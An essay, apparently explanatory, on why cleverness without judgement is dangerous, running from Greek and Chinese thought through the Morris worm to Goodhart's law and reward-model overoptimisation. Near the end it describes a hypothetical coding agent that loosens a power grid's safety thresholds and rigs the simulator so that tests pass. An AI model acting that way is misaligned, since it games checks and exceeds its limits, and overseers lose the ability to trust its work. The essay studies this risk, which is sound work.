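# Cleverness without judgement: why it is thought dangerous, how mentors and apprenticeship limited the harm, and what this means for supervising AI

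## The saying, its terms and its oldest versions

An old saying holds that a clever agent without judgement is more dangerous than a dull one. Nobody knows who said it first. Greek authors wrote versions of it in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, and a Chinese historian made it a rule for appointing officials in the eleventh century AD. In a 2025 letter for the Steve Jobs Archive, the computer scientist Alan Kay applied it to humanity as a whole. Kay wrote that mathematics, science and industry have multiplied human powers by factors of billions, but that people still have the brains of their cave-dwelling ancestors when they deal with waste, the use of power and slow changes.

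Every society has to give responsibility to able people with little experience, and many use arrangements such as apprenticeships, mentors and licences that widen in stages to limit the damage those people do while they learn. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision about how much responsibility to give systems that can do skilled work. How much they can borrow from the older arrangements depends partly on whether the saying is true, and in which sense.

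### Terms

Cleverness is the power to find and carry out effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. Ability and capability mean the same thing, and capability is the usual term when discussing machines. A burglar who opens a safe and a locksmith who opens it for the owner may be equally clever. Judgement means being able to choose sound goals, foresee consequences and know when not to act. It includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, so a locksmith who sees that a mechanism is unfamiliar and leaves it alone is using judgement.

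Reach is how much an agent's actions can affect, which depends on how many actions it takes and how much is at stake in each. A misplaced decimal point can do far more harm in a hospital's standard dosing table than in a private notebook. Supervision means that someone else can see, correct or stop an agent's actions before or soon after they take effect, as when a senior surgeon stands beside a junior one.

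An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs, with little or no human help at each step. Alignment means both the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and the degree to which they do.

Judgement has several parts, and people who repeat the saying rarely specify which one they think the clever agent lacks. The agent may have bad aims, it may have good aims but misjudge what its actions will bring about, or it may not recognise the limits of its knowledge and so neither stop nor ask for help. These faults need different remedies. Experience improves the foresight of a well-meaning beginner, but it makes a swindler more effective. Advice helps people only if they suspect that they need it.

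### Bad aims

The best-known Greek version is in Book VII of Plato's *The Republic*. Socrates argues there that education turns the soul so that the sight it already has falls on the right things, rather than putting sight into blind eyes. He says that other good qualities come by habit and practice, but the power of thought is always present and becomes useful or harmful depending on the direction it faces. His example is the clever rogue, who sees very sharply how to get what he wants and does more harm the cleverer he is, because his sight serves evil.

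Socrates says that if someone had freed the rogue in childhood from his appetites for food and pleasure, he would have used the same sharp sight just as well to see the truth. The passage argues for educating gifted people early, and it does not support preferring people without gifts.

Plato's student Aristotle made the point more precisely in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he defined cleverness as the ability to do what leads to a chosen target, and to hit it. Cleverness is praiseworthy when the target is noble, he wrote, but "if the target is bad, the cleverness is ruthless." Practical wisdom (*phronesis*, which some translators render as prudence) requires both cleverness and goodness, because virtue of character makes a person aim at the right target. In his account, wickedness distorts people's view of the goals from which they reason about action, so a bad person may reason correctly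 from a wrong starting point.

Elsewhere in the same book, Aristotle distinguishes skill from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate errors with accidental ones. In a craft, the person who errs on purpose is better than the one who errs by accident, since a potter who spoils a pot deliberately may still be a master. In matters of practical wisdom, the deliberate error is worse, because someone who chooses to act badly lacks practical wisdom.

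The definitions of cleverness and judgement given above follow Aristotle fairly closely, but they draw a sharper line between the two than he may have intended. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, an article in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, takes cleverness (*deinotes*, which it translates as "cunning") to be skill in carrying out a decision. On this reading, practical wisdom covers execution as well as deliberation, so the wise person must also be cunning. The article opposes a common interpretation on which reason only finds means to goals that something else has set, and scholars disagree about which reading is right. On either reading, a person without cleverness cannot be practically wise, so Aristotle does not support the hope that dullness brings safety.

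Aristotle also asked why people need practical wisdom if they can obey someone who has it, a question that bears directly on supervision. We want to be healthy, he observed, but we leave the study of medicine to doctors. Part of his reply is that doing what a just person does is different from acting justly. Someone who follows the law unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some ulterior reason does the right things but does not choose them for their own sake.

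That is a good answer for someone who wants to become virtuous. But it also allows that a clever person under wise direction can do everything a wise person would do, which is much of what someone who only wants to prevent harm needs. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* qualifies this. If carrying out an action well has to express the agent's own understanding of why the action is fine, then a wise adviser's orders cannot guide a person through all of it. Written instructions fall short in a similar way when a situation arises that their author did not foresee.

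### Misjudged consequences

A person can mean well, reason well and still do damage. Aristotle examined this failing in the young. They become good at geometry and mathematics, he wrote, but nobody thinks a young person can have practical wisdom. He explained that practical wisdom concerns particular cases as well as general rules. People learn about particular cases by experience, and "it is length of time that gives experience." The objects of mathematics exist by abstraction, so a boy can grasp them fully without having lived long. In subjects whose first principles come from experience, the young "have no conviction" about those principles "but merely use the proper language."

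Teachers and employers still meet the kind of learner the last remark describes, who talks like an expert before understanding like one. Fluency is much easier to observe than understanding, so anyone who grants responsibility because someone talks fluently will sometimes grant it too early.

Aristotle gives the example of a person deciding whether to drink some water, who can be wrong about the rule (all heavy water is bad) or about the case (this water is heavy). Knowing the rule doesn't prevent the second mistake. In a neighbouring chapter, he says that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that white meat is healthy but not which meats are white.

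That chapter also contains a case that fits the saying badly. Aristotle mentions Thales and Anaxagoras, two early philosophers, as men who knew remarkable and difficult things but were ignorant of their own advantage. He calls their knowledge useless, but he does not call it dangerous. Their cleverness without practical wisdom did little harm because they were not looking for human goods or using their learning to run anyone's affairs. The model of practical wisdom in the *Ethics* is Pericles, who led Athens and whose misjudgements could lead to a great many deaths.

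Aristotle's only evidence about the young was common opinion, and he went on to explain why it was right. Psychologists have since measured reasoning and self-restraint separately in young people, and their results only partly support him.

### Ignorance that does not recognise itself

The third failing is the hardest for people to correct in themselves. In *Laws*, Plato's last and longest dialogue, an Athenian visitor explains the causes of crime to two companions. The causes are passions such as anger and fear, the pull of pleasure, and ignorance, which he divides into two kinds. Simple ignorance is not knowing something, and it leads to lighter offences. In double ignorance, people also believe that they do know, a belief the visitor calls a "conceit of wisdom."

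Double ignorance leads people with power and strength to commit enormous crimes. In the weak it leads only to the errors of children and old men, for which the lawgiver should write the mildest laws of all. Both groups have the same state of mind, and the difference in harm comes entirely from what they are able to do.

This passage comes closer than any other ancient one to analysing the saying, but it does not mention cleverness. Plato says that false confidence is dangerous when combined with power. Cleverness is one way to gain power, and quick success may also increase the confidence. But a dull person who inherits a throne has power without cleverness, and on Plato's account is just as dangerous.

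The visitor adds that people call one man master of his passions and another their slave, but nobody talks of mastering ignorance. A person can feel anger or desire and fight it, but a false belief feels like a true one to the person who holds it. The visitor then strictly separates this failing from bad aims. He calls it injustice when anger, fear, desire or jealousy rules a soul, even if no harm results. When a sincere opinion about what is best rules instead, he calls the conduct just, even if the opinion is sometimes mistaken and someone suffers for it. This distinction helps a court decide whom to blame but does little for the people harmed.

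An older version shows how people can misuse the idea. *History of the Peloponnesian War*, by Thucydides, records a debate at Athens in 427 BC in which the politician Cleon argues that "ignorance combined with self-restraint is more serviceable than cleverness combined with recklessness." Cleon says that shrewd people want to appear wiser than the laws and to win every public discussion, and that they generally bring their cities to ruin. Simpler people, he says, mistrust their own insight and generally prosper because they judge speeches impartially instead of competing in them.

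This describes well why self-doubt is valuable, but Cleon was arguing against second thoughts. The Athenians had voted to kill all the grown men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and to enslave the women and children. The next day some of them wanted to reconsider. Cleon defended the massacre by praising simple people who leave decisions alone. The assembly narrowly reversed its vote after another speaker, Diodotus, argued for careful deliberation. Cleon could not imagine being wrong, and the people he accused of cleverness had better judgement that day than he did.

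### Sima Guang's rule for appointing officials

The Chinese historian Sima Guang recommended, as a rule of government, choosing the dull over the clever, which none of the Greek philosophers quoted so far does. A biographical note from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) gives his dates as 1019 to 1086 and describes him as a leading opponent of the minister Wang Anshi's reforms. His major work, the *Zizhi tongjian* or *Comprehensive Mirror to Aid in Government*, covers 1,362 years in 294 sections, and Texas A&M International University (TAMIU) calls it the first comprehensive chronological history of China.

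The rule comes near the beginning, in a comment on the fall of Zhi Bo, who headed the strongest noble house in the state of Jin. He demanded land from the other great houses and besieged the one that refused. In 453 BC his own allies changed sides and destroyed him. Years earlier, a kinsman had argued against making him heir, saying that he surpassed other men in looks, archery, accomplishments, eloquence and resolve but had no humanity.

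Sima Guang drew a general lesson, which Shi Kuanwen (施寬文, 2023), in *司馬光與曹操的用人觀* ("Sima Guang's and Cao Cao's views on employing people"), quotes at length. Talent means keen perception and strength of will. Virtue means being upright, fair and balanced. Talent is the resource on which virtue draws, and virtue is the commander of talent. Sima Guang then sorted people by how much they have of each:

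| Kind of person | Talent and virtue | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Both in full | 1 |
| Gentleman | More virtue than talent | 2 |
| Fool | Neither | 3 |
| Small man | More talent than virtue | 4 |

Sima Guang therefore advised a ruler who could find neither a sage nor a gentleman to appoint a fool rather than a small man, because a fool is easier to control. A fool who wants to do wrong lacks the wit to plan it and the strength to finish it, and Sima Guang compared him to a suckling puppy that attacks a person and is easily held off. The small man is cunning enough to succeed in his schemes and daring enough to be violent, so Sima Guang compared him to a tiger with wings. He thought rulers often choose badly because virtue inspires awe and keeps people at a distance, while talent attracts them and makes them overlook a lack of virtue.

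The argument works best for bad aims. If someone intends harm, everyone else is better off the less able that person is. It works less well for the other two failings, and it has a gap. The puppy is harmless because it is small, but a fool whom the ruler appoints to high office gains soldiers, tax collectors and the power to sign orders. Sima Guang has to assume that someone above the fool is watching and can step in. Without that assumption, the fool in office looks much like Plato's man of false wisdom who holds power.

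Hu Sanxing, who annotated the *Zizhi tongjian* in the thirteenth century, read the comment on Zhi Bo as a veiled attack on Wang Anshi's party. Shi answers that Sima Guang had finished this part of the history before Wang's reforms began in 1069, so he did not invent the argument to attack them. Shi accepts that Sima Guang may have used such passages politically later, when he read the work aloud to the emperor. One of the reformers accused him of this at the time.

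### The case for talent

Some eight centuries earlier the warlord Cao Cao (155–220), who controlled northern China in the last years of the Han dynasty, ordered the opposite. Officials then gained office through local recommendation, a system that, according to the Hong Kong educational website Chiculture, had led to corruption and cliques. Cao Cao issued three edicts on recruitment. In the first, in 210, he asked how Duke Huan of Qi could have come to dominate the other lords if only incorruptible men were fit for office. In 214 he wrote that good conduct and enterprise do not always go together, and that a shortcoming is no reason to reject a man.

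The edict of 217 is the bluntest. Shi reports that Cao Cao held up as an example the general Wu Qi, who had killed his wife to win a ruler's trust, spent his fortune seeking office and stayed away when his mother died. Yet while Wu Qi served the state of Wei, its neighbour Qin did not dare to march east. Cao Cao told his officials to recommend everyone they knew of who understood government and war, even people who were neither humane nor dutiful to their parents.

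According to Chiculture, the policy brought many talented people into Cao Cao's service. Kamiya Noriko (神矢法子, 1974), in *魏前期の人才主義* ("The principle of talent in early Wei"), finds that recruitment by ability still worked well under the first emperors of the Wei dynasty, which Cao Cao's son founded. Family rank began to count for more only after the Sima clan had taken control of the government. That clan had risen through the service of Sima Yi, a very able minister to Cao Cao and his heirs, and it took the throne in 266. This illustrates Sima Guang's point well, but it is a single case, and dynasties that recruited by family or by reputation for virtue also lost their thrones to ministers.

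The best argument on this side came from Xu Gan (170–217), a writer who served for a time on Cao Cao's staff. In *Zhi xing* (智行, "Wisdom and conduct"), a chapter of his *Balanced Discourses*, he imagines a questioner who asks whether a sage who could not have both would choose people of brilliant understanding or people of pure and earnest conduct. Xu Gan answers that the sage would choose the brilliant, because understanding makes a people prosper. It also allows people to detect bad men. When courtiers recommended two unfit officials to the legendary emperor Yao, he already knew how the two men behaved, while everyone else had yet to be convinced.

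Xu Gan then lists good people whose lack of understanding did great harm. The young King Cheng of Zhou loved his family but did not see that his uncle, the Duke of Zhou, was putting down a rebellion for him. By doubting the duke, he helped the rebels and nearly undid the work of the dynasty's founders. King Yan of Xu practised benevolence, neglected his army and lost his state. Duke Xiang of Song kept to his principles without weighing circumstances and ended up a prisoner. None of these rulers had bad aims, but each ruled a state, so people could not hold them off as easily as a puppy.

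The questioner then asks about someone who has talent but behaves badly. Xu Gan replies that it is a matter of degree, just as water overcomes fire but a pint of it does not put out a burning forest. Guan Zhong, Duke Huan's chief minister, had gone over to his former lord's enemy and lived extravagantly, but Confucius praised him because he had restored order to the world. Xu Gan draws the line at a person with many faults and little ability, who can cause disorder but cannot achieve anything. He writes that this is why Confucius executed Shaozheng Mao. This limit does not cover the case that worried Sima Guang, a person of great ability and great wickedness. An older account, in the *Xunzi*, describes Shaozheng Mao as a man of formidable gifts, which suggests that Xu Gan's rule was less tidy than he made it look.

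Sima Guang and Xu Gan disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use their words differently. Sima Guang's talent is perception and force of will, which is close to cleverness as defined above. Xu Gan's brilliance is mostly judgement, since his brilliant person wards off disaster at its first sign, resolves doubts, understands what a change in circumstances requires and is not swayed by flattery. Xu Gan is comparing a person who has foresight but is no saint with a saint who lacks foresight, while Sima Guang is comparing a dangerous schemer with a harmless person, so it is possible to agree with both.

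Sima Guang did not keep strictly to his own rule either. In an earlier essay, Shi shows that he judged able but flawed rulers leniently. He called Cao Cao narrow, deceitful and jealous of gifted men, but praised him for finding talent among the humble and bringing most of the country to peace. He wrote that Empress Wu Zetian, whose murders he recorded in detail, saw clearly and decided well. He was severe with ministers. Feng Dao had governed competently under five dynasties, but Sima Guang dismissed his achievements as minor because he had been loyal to none of them. Shi attributes the leniency towards rulers to the weight Sima Guang gave to good government and the welfare of the people. Another reason may be that the rule about fools was advice on whom to appoint, and a historian judging a dead ruler has no appointment to make.

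Late in life, Sima Guang proposed recruiting officials under ten categories, and wrote that a court which dwells on people's faults will have nobody left to employ. His history includes a story with a similar point. A lord refused to use a capable commander because the man had once taken two eggs from the people while collecting taxes. The philosopher Zisi told the lord that a good carpenter does not throw away a great tree for a few feet of rot.

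The history also records a compromise. In 632 Emperor Taizong of Tang told his minister Wei Zheng that he had to choose officials with care, since one bad appointment draws in others. Wei Zheng agreed, and added that a ruler should choose for talent alone, without examining conduct, while the country is in disorder, but should employ only people who have both once it is at peace. Shi uses this to explain the difference between Cao Cao, who lived through a civil war, and Sima Guang, who served a settled empire. Wei Zheng gave no reason for the rule, but a plausible reason is that a state close to collapse may not survive long enough to suffer from a treacherous general, while a state at peace can leave a post empty for a while and has more to lose if it fills the post badly.

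## How ability multiplies the harm of a mistake

A short formula puts numbers on Plato's remark that false confidence does far more harm in the strong than in the weak:

Expected harm = number of actions × chance of a serious error per action × loss per error × share of errors not caught

An agent's reach consists of the number of actions it takes and the loss from each error. The chance of an error depends on the agent's skill and judgement, and the share of errors that nobody catches depends on supervision.

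Suppose a novice takes 100 actions, makes a serious error in 5% of them and causes a loss of 1,000 each time. If nobody checks the work, the expected harm is 5,000. An abler agent takes 10,000 actions and errs in only 1% of them, at the same loss per error. Its expected harm is 100,000, twenty times the novice's, because it takes a hundred times as many actions at a fifth of the error rate. A supervisor who catches 95% of its errors in time brings the expected harm back to 5,000.

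So ability raises harm only if reach grows by a larger factor than the rate of uncaught error falls. In the example, reach grew a hundredfold and the error rate fell fivefold. Without a supervisor, the abler agent would have to err only once in 2,000 actions to do no more harm than the novice. In practice, people also tend to give abler agents more important work. If the loss per error rises to 10,000, the supervisor has to catch 99.5% of the errors to bring the total loss back to 5,000.

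Supervision also gets harder as an agent's reach grows. A supervisor who has time to check 100 actions can review everything the novice does. If the same supervisor checks a random 100 of the abler agent's 10,000 actions, they will find about 1% of the errors and leave the harm at 99,000.

The formula leaves out benefits, which can make the abler agent the better choice even when it does more harm. The abler agent's errors cost 10 per action on average, and the novice's cost 50. If each action brings in 60 before losses, the novice earns a net 1,000 and the abler agent 500,000. An employer who can absorb the losses should hire the abler agent. The saying applies better where the losses fall on other people or where nobody can make up for them.

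The same average harm can also come from separate errors or from many errors at once. If the abler agent's errors are independent, there will be about 100 of them, and a supervisor who sees the first few can step in. If all 10,000 actions instead follow one rule that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected harm is still 100,000, but there is a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of losing 10 million. Computers make this second pattern common because they can repeat one decision thousands of times before anyone checks the result.

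### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then linked universities, government bodies and military sites. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's appeal judgment in his criminal case, describes his goal as showing that network security was inadequate. He wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

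One copy per machine was enough for that, and many copies would slow a machine and eventually crash it. Morris therefore programmed the worm to check whether a machine already had a copy, and to leave it alone if the answer was yes. But he foresaw that other programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

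The one-in-seven rule was harmless only if each machine rarely received the question. Shutting down a computer, which people typically did every week or two, killed the worm on it. A machine that got seven questions between shutdowns would end up with one extra copy, while a machine that got 700 would end up with a hundred. Each new copy also searched for other machines, so the questions multiplied along with the copies. According to the Second Circuit, Morris underestimated how often machines would get the question, and the shutdowns would have kept copies from piling up if his estimate had been right.

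He soon noticed that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, and contacted a friend at Harvard. They sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Machines crashed or froze at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, estimates that it affected at least one in 20 Internet computers and that administrators at infected sites spent at least a day fighting it.

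Cornell's provost appointed a commission to investigate the worm. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reported in the university's newspaper that the commission called its release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences." Comer (1989), in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*, posted a fuller copy of the article to an online discussion group, including the commission's findings. The commission concluded that Morris probably intended the worm to spread widely but probably did not intend it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted the worm to replicate uncontrollably. It could not confirm press reports of 6,000 infected computers, but put the number "surely in the thousands." It dismissed an industry association's $96 million damage estimate as grossly exaggerated.

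Morris declined to speak to the commission on his lawyer's advice, so its view of his intentions rests on computer files, telephone records and interviews with people who knew him. If that view is right, he misjudged the consequences rather than meaning to do damage. But he had no permission to run programs on most of those machines, and he released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. American law was stricter about sincere mistakes than Plato's Athenian. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction because prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the loss. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Cornell had already suspended him after its academic integrity board recommended keeping him out until the autumn of 1990 (Markoff,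 1989, *Cornell Suspends Computer Student*).

The case fits the saying less well than it first appears to. The commission thought that many students, including undergraduates, could have written the worm. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* describes it as neither the work of a genius nor the act of a criminal. Morris was able, but the worm's reach came mostly from the network, which would have given the same reach to anyone who could write such a program.

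Morris also had no supervision. He had discussed computer security with fellow students but told nobody at Cornell what he was building. He apparently skipped the orientation meetings where the department explained its rules on computer abuse, although he had a written copy. The commission remarked that "his peers and mentors gave no clear guidance" on what to do about security flaws. If a colleague had asked how many times a day one machine might get the question, a rough calculation could well have exposed the error.

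### The sorcerer's apprentice

Goethe told a similar story in 1797 in his ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Alone in the house, the apprentice uses one of his master's spells to make a broom fetch water for a bath. The spell works, but he has forgotten the word that ends it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves get up and carry on, so the water rises twice as fast. The master comes home and stops them with a command.

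The boy wanted something harmless, and the broom did exactly what he ordered. But he had learned to start the work before he had learned to stop it, and when he tried to correct it, he doubled the number of actions.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the fable to machines that learn. Computer programs had by then begun to improve at draughts through practice. According to its subheading, such machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers." Wiener often returned to speed, and the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) reports that he considered it the most basic reason technology can escape control even when responsible engineers deploy it. In terms of the formula, a person who needs an hour to understand one action cannot catch the errors of a machine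 that takes a thousand actions in that hour.

Wiener added a danger that the broom does not illustrate. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his example of a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. More ability does not help here, because a strong player would find the disastrous policy that a weak one would miss.

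### Choosing the plan that looks best

A simple model makes Wiener's worry more exact. An agent compares *n* plans and adopts the one that looks best. A cleverer agent can think of more plans. Each plan's apparent value is its true value plus an estimation error. True values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are independent of the true values and also normal with mean 0, but their standard deviation is 2.

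Apparent values then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, of which true value contributes one fifth. On average, therefore, a plan is worth a fifth of what it appears to be worth. The rest follows from the expected maximum of *n* normal draws, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives as close to √(2 log *n*) standard deviations when *n* is large. For smaller numbers of plans, exact values are available:

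| Plans compared | Apparent value of the chosen plan | True value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

The agent's estimate of any plan picked in advance is right on average. It goes wrong only because it chooses the plan that looks best, which is usually one whose error happened to be favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

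But the table does not support the saying. Disappointment and true value both grow with the number of plans compared, so the agent that compares 1,000 plans overestimates its results by more than the agent that compares ten, but still does better.

Overconfidence does damage when acting uses up resources. Suppose that carrying out any plan uses resources worth 3, and that the agent may also do nothing. An agent that believes its own estimates will act whenever it values a plan at more than 3. With one plan to consider, it rarely acts, and it loses about 0.2 on average. With ten plans the average loss is about 1.3, and with a hundred it is about 1.9, because a hundred plans nearly always include one that looks worth more than 3. With a thousand, the loss falls to about 1.55 because the chosen plans are somewhat better. An agent that divided its estimates by five would almost never act and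 would lose almost nothing. It would be no better at finding plans, but it would know how far to trust its estimates, which is part of judgement as defined earlier.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call the same problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a university that wants good scientists may count citations, and soon have scientists who are better at collecting citations than at doing science.

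How badly a measure fails depends mainly on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error, as in the model above. They found that when the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, pushing the measure up can push the goal down.

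If the errors in estimating plans' value are all moderate, a plan that looks superb is probably fairly good but somewhat overestimated. If a few errors are huge, it is more likely an ordinary plan with a huge overestimate. Searching through more plans then mostly finds larger errors, and the true value of the chosen plan falls back towards the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated how selective one can be when errors have such tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of human performance come close to that.

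*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the Goodhart effect benign when optimising the measure keeps helping, weak when further optimisation becomes useless, and strong when it becomes harmful. Errors are seldom independent of true values, so these results would have little practical use if they required independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and found that dependence does not change the kind of effect as long as both the goal and the error have light tails.

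Developers often train an AI system against a reward model, a program that has learned from people's choices to score answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors in the scores are light-tailed, loosening the limits on training can raise true usefulness without bound. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can earn arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than before training. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for those models, but they warned that future sources of reward could have heavier tails, as many real-world quantities do.

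Newer work shows that light tails do not guarantee safety. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a common technique in which a language model writes *n* answers to a problem and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The method succeeds when the best-scoring correct answer outscores every wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed and correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Extra answers help at first because the difference in averages matters most when *n* is small. As *n* grows, the difference in spread matters more, and a wrong answer eventually gets the highest score.

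Yano and colleagues derived an approximate turning point:

*n*\* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the success rate peaks at about seven answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, it peaks at about 3,000. Past the peak, the success rate falls, in theory to zero, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

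They tested the idea on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using six reward models and 10,000 answers per pairing. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger spread, a combination that makes it risky to choose from more answers. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. Stopping at a turning point estimated from the scores alone improved accuracy in those cases. All of the problems had checkable answers, so the finding may not apply to questions of taste or policy.

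Another way to limit the damage is to match the amount of optimisation to how much is known about the goal. In experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2023, true performance rose at first, then levelled off or fell as training pushed harder on a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(*K*, log *M*), where *K* measures how far training moves the system from its original behaviour and *M* is the number of human comparisons from which the reward model learned.

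The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so pushing *K* far beyond log *M* gains nothing and risks harm. Because of the logarithm, when data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger model in place of human judges. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They concluded that the process closely resembles choosing among normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, which is nearly the plan-picking model above.

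### Ruinous plans

With independent heavy-tailed errors, an agent that searches too hard does worse than one that searches moderately, but about as well as one that picks at random. The saying makes the stronger claim that the clever agent does worse than the dull one. That can happen when the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers, or when a few disastrous plans look excellent.

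Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that loses 100, and that it looks better than any ordinary plan, so an agent that finds it will choose it. An agent comparing ten plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. This is an average loss of 0.1, which still leaves the agent ahead by about 0.6. An agent comparing 1,000 plans has an almost 10% chance of finding one, and it loses about 8 on average. The less able agent is safer because it compares so few plans that it almost never finds the disaster.

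Moderate use of a measure may give no warning of this. *Embedded Agency (2019)* describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018. The regressional kind is the disappointment in the table above. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, and in the adversarial kind, other agents manipulate the measure. The extremal kind occurs when strong optimisation reaches situations where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. Weak optimisers never reach those situations, so a long record of good results from them is poor evidence about what a strong one will do.

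In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a version of the idea that cleverness without judgement is dangerous for AI. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly and pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, but extraordinary competence leads to catastrophe unless the designer conveys an enormous amount of information about what people want. The designer would have to describe a safe outcome and a great many alternatives, because any particular outcome is unlikely to be achievable.

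Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. A highly capable agent whose objective is to reduce outages and pass simulation tests might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns. It could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them and alter the simulator so the tests still pass. There would be fewer outages but a greater risk of a catastrophic blackout.

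The proof's main weakness is that it assumes the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. Human preferences are much more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues also proved a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argued that the amount of information required would probably still be prohibitive. That depends on how much an agent can infer about one kind of outcome from another, which they left to future work. The theorem also concerns fixed objectives, and they suggested that an agent that keeps learning people's preferences while it works might avoid the problem.

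In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers distinguished catastrophes from ordinary losses by comparing an agent's results with two reference points. The first is the value people would have had without the agent. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unconnected to human preferences, as if nobody had ever improved anything. A robot that breaks a vase produces a result slightly below the first point. An agent approaches the second by undoing what past human effort has built, which it can do without malice.

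Their remedy in the earlier paper is to limit the agent's capability, either by keeping its behaviour close to a known starting point or by stopping its learning early. They proved that, however little the designer conveys about people's preferences, some objective optimised to a limited degree gives better results than uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. A designer cannot work out the right limit from the theorem, and setting it too low gives up much of the agent's value.

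## Reasoning and self-restraint in adolescents

Limiting an able agent makes most sense when its judgement lags behind its ability. Aristotle saw such a lag in young people, who he thought could master mathematics but lacked the experience for practical wisdom. Modern psychologists have looked for it in adolescents, but they have mostly measured psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. This is narrower than practical wisdom. It covers one part of judgement, knowing when not to act, and reveals little about whether a person's goals are sound.

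Several of these studies report a maturity gap, a period of some years when young people reason as well as adults but do not yet have as much self-restraint.

### Tests in eleven countries

Most of the early evidence came from the United States and other Western countries. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, looked for the gap in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Research staff tested people individually, often at home or at school, in two-hour sessions on a computer. Three tasks made up the score for cognitive capacity and four made up the score for psychosocial maturity:

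| Score | Task | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Digit span | Longest string of digits recalled in reverse order |
| Cognitive capacity | Working memory | Accuracy, out of eight |
| Cognitive capacity | Verbal fluency | Words produced in one minute |
| Psychosocial maturity | Resistance to peer influence | Answers to a questionnaire about oneself |
| Psychosocial maturity | Delay discounting | How much a reward loses its appeal when it comes later |
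| Psychosocial maturity | Iowa gambling task | How far the player learns to avoid decks of cards that lose money |
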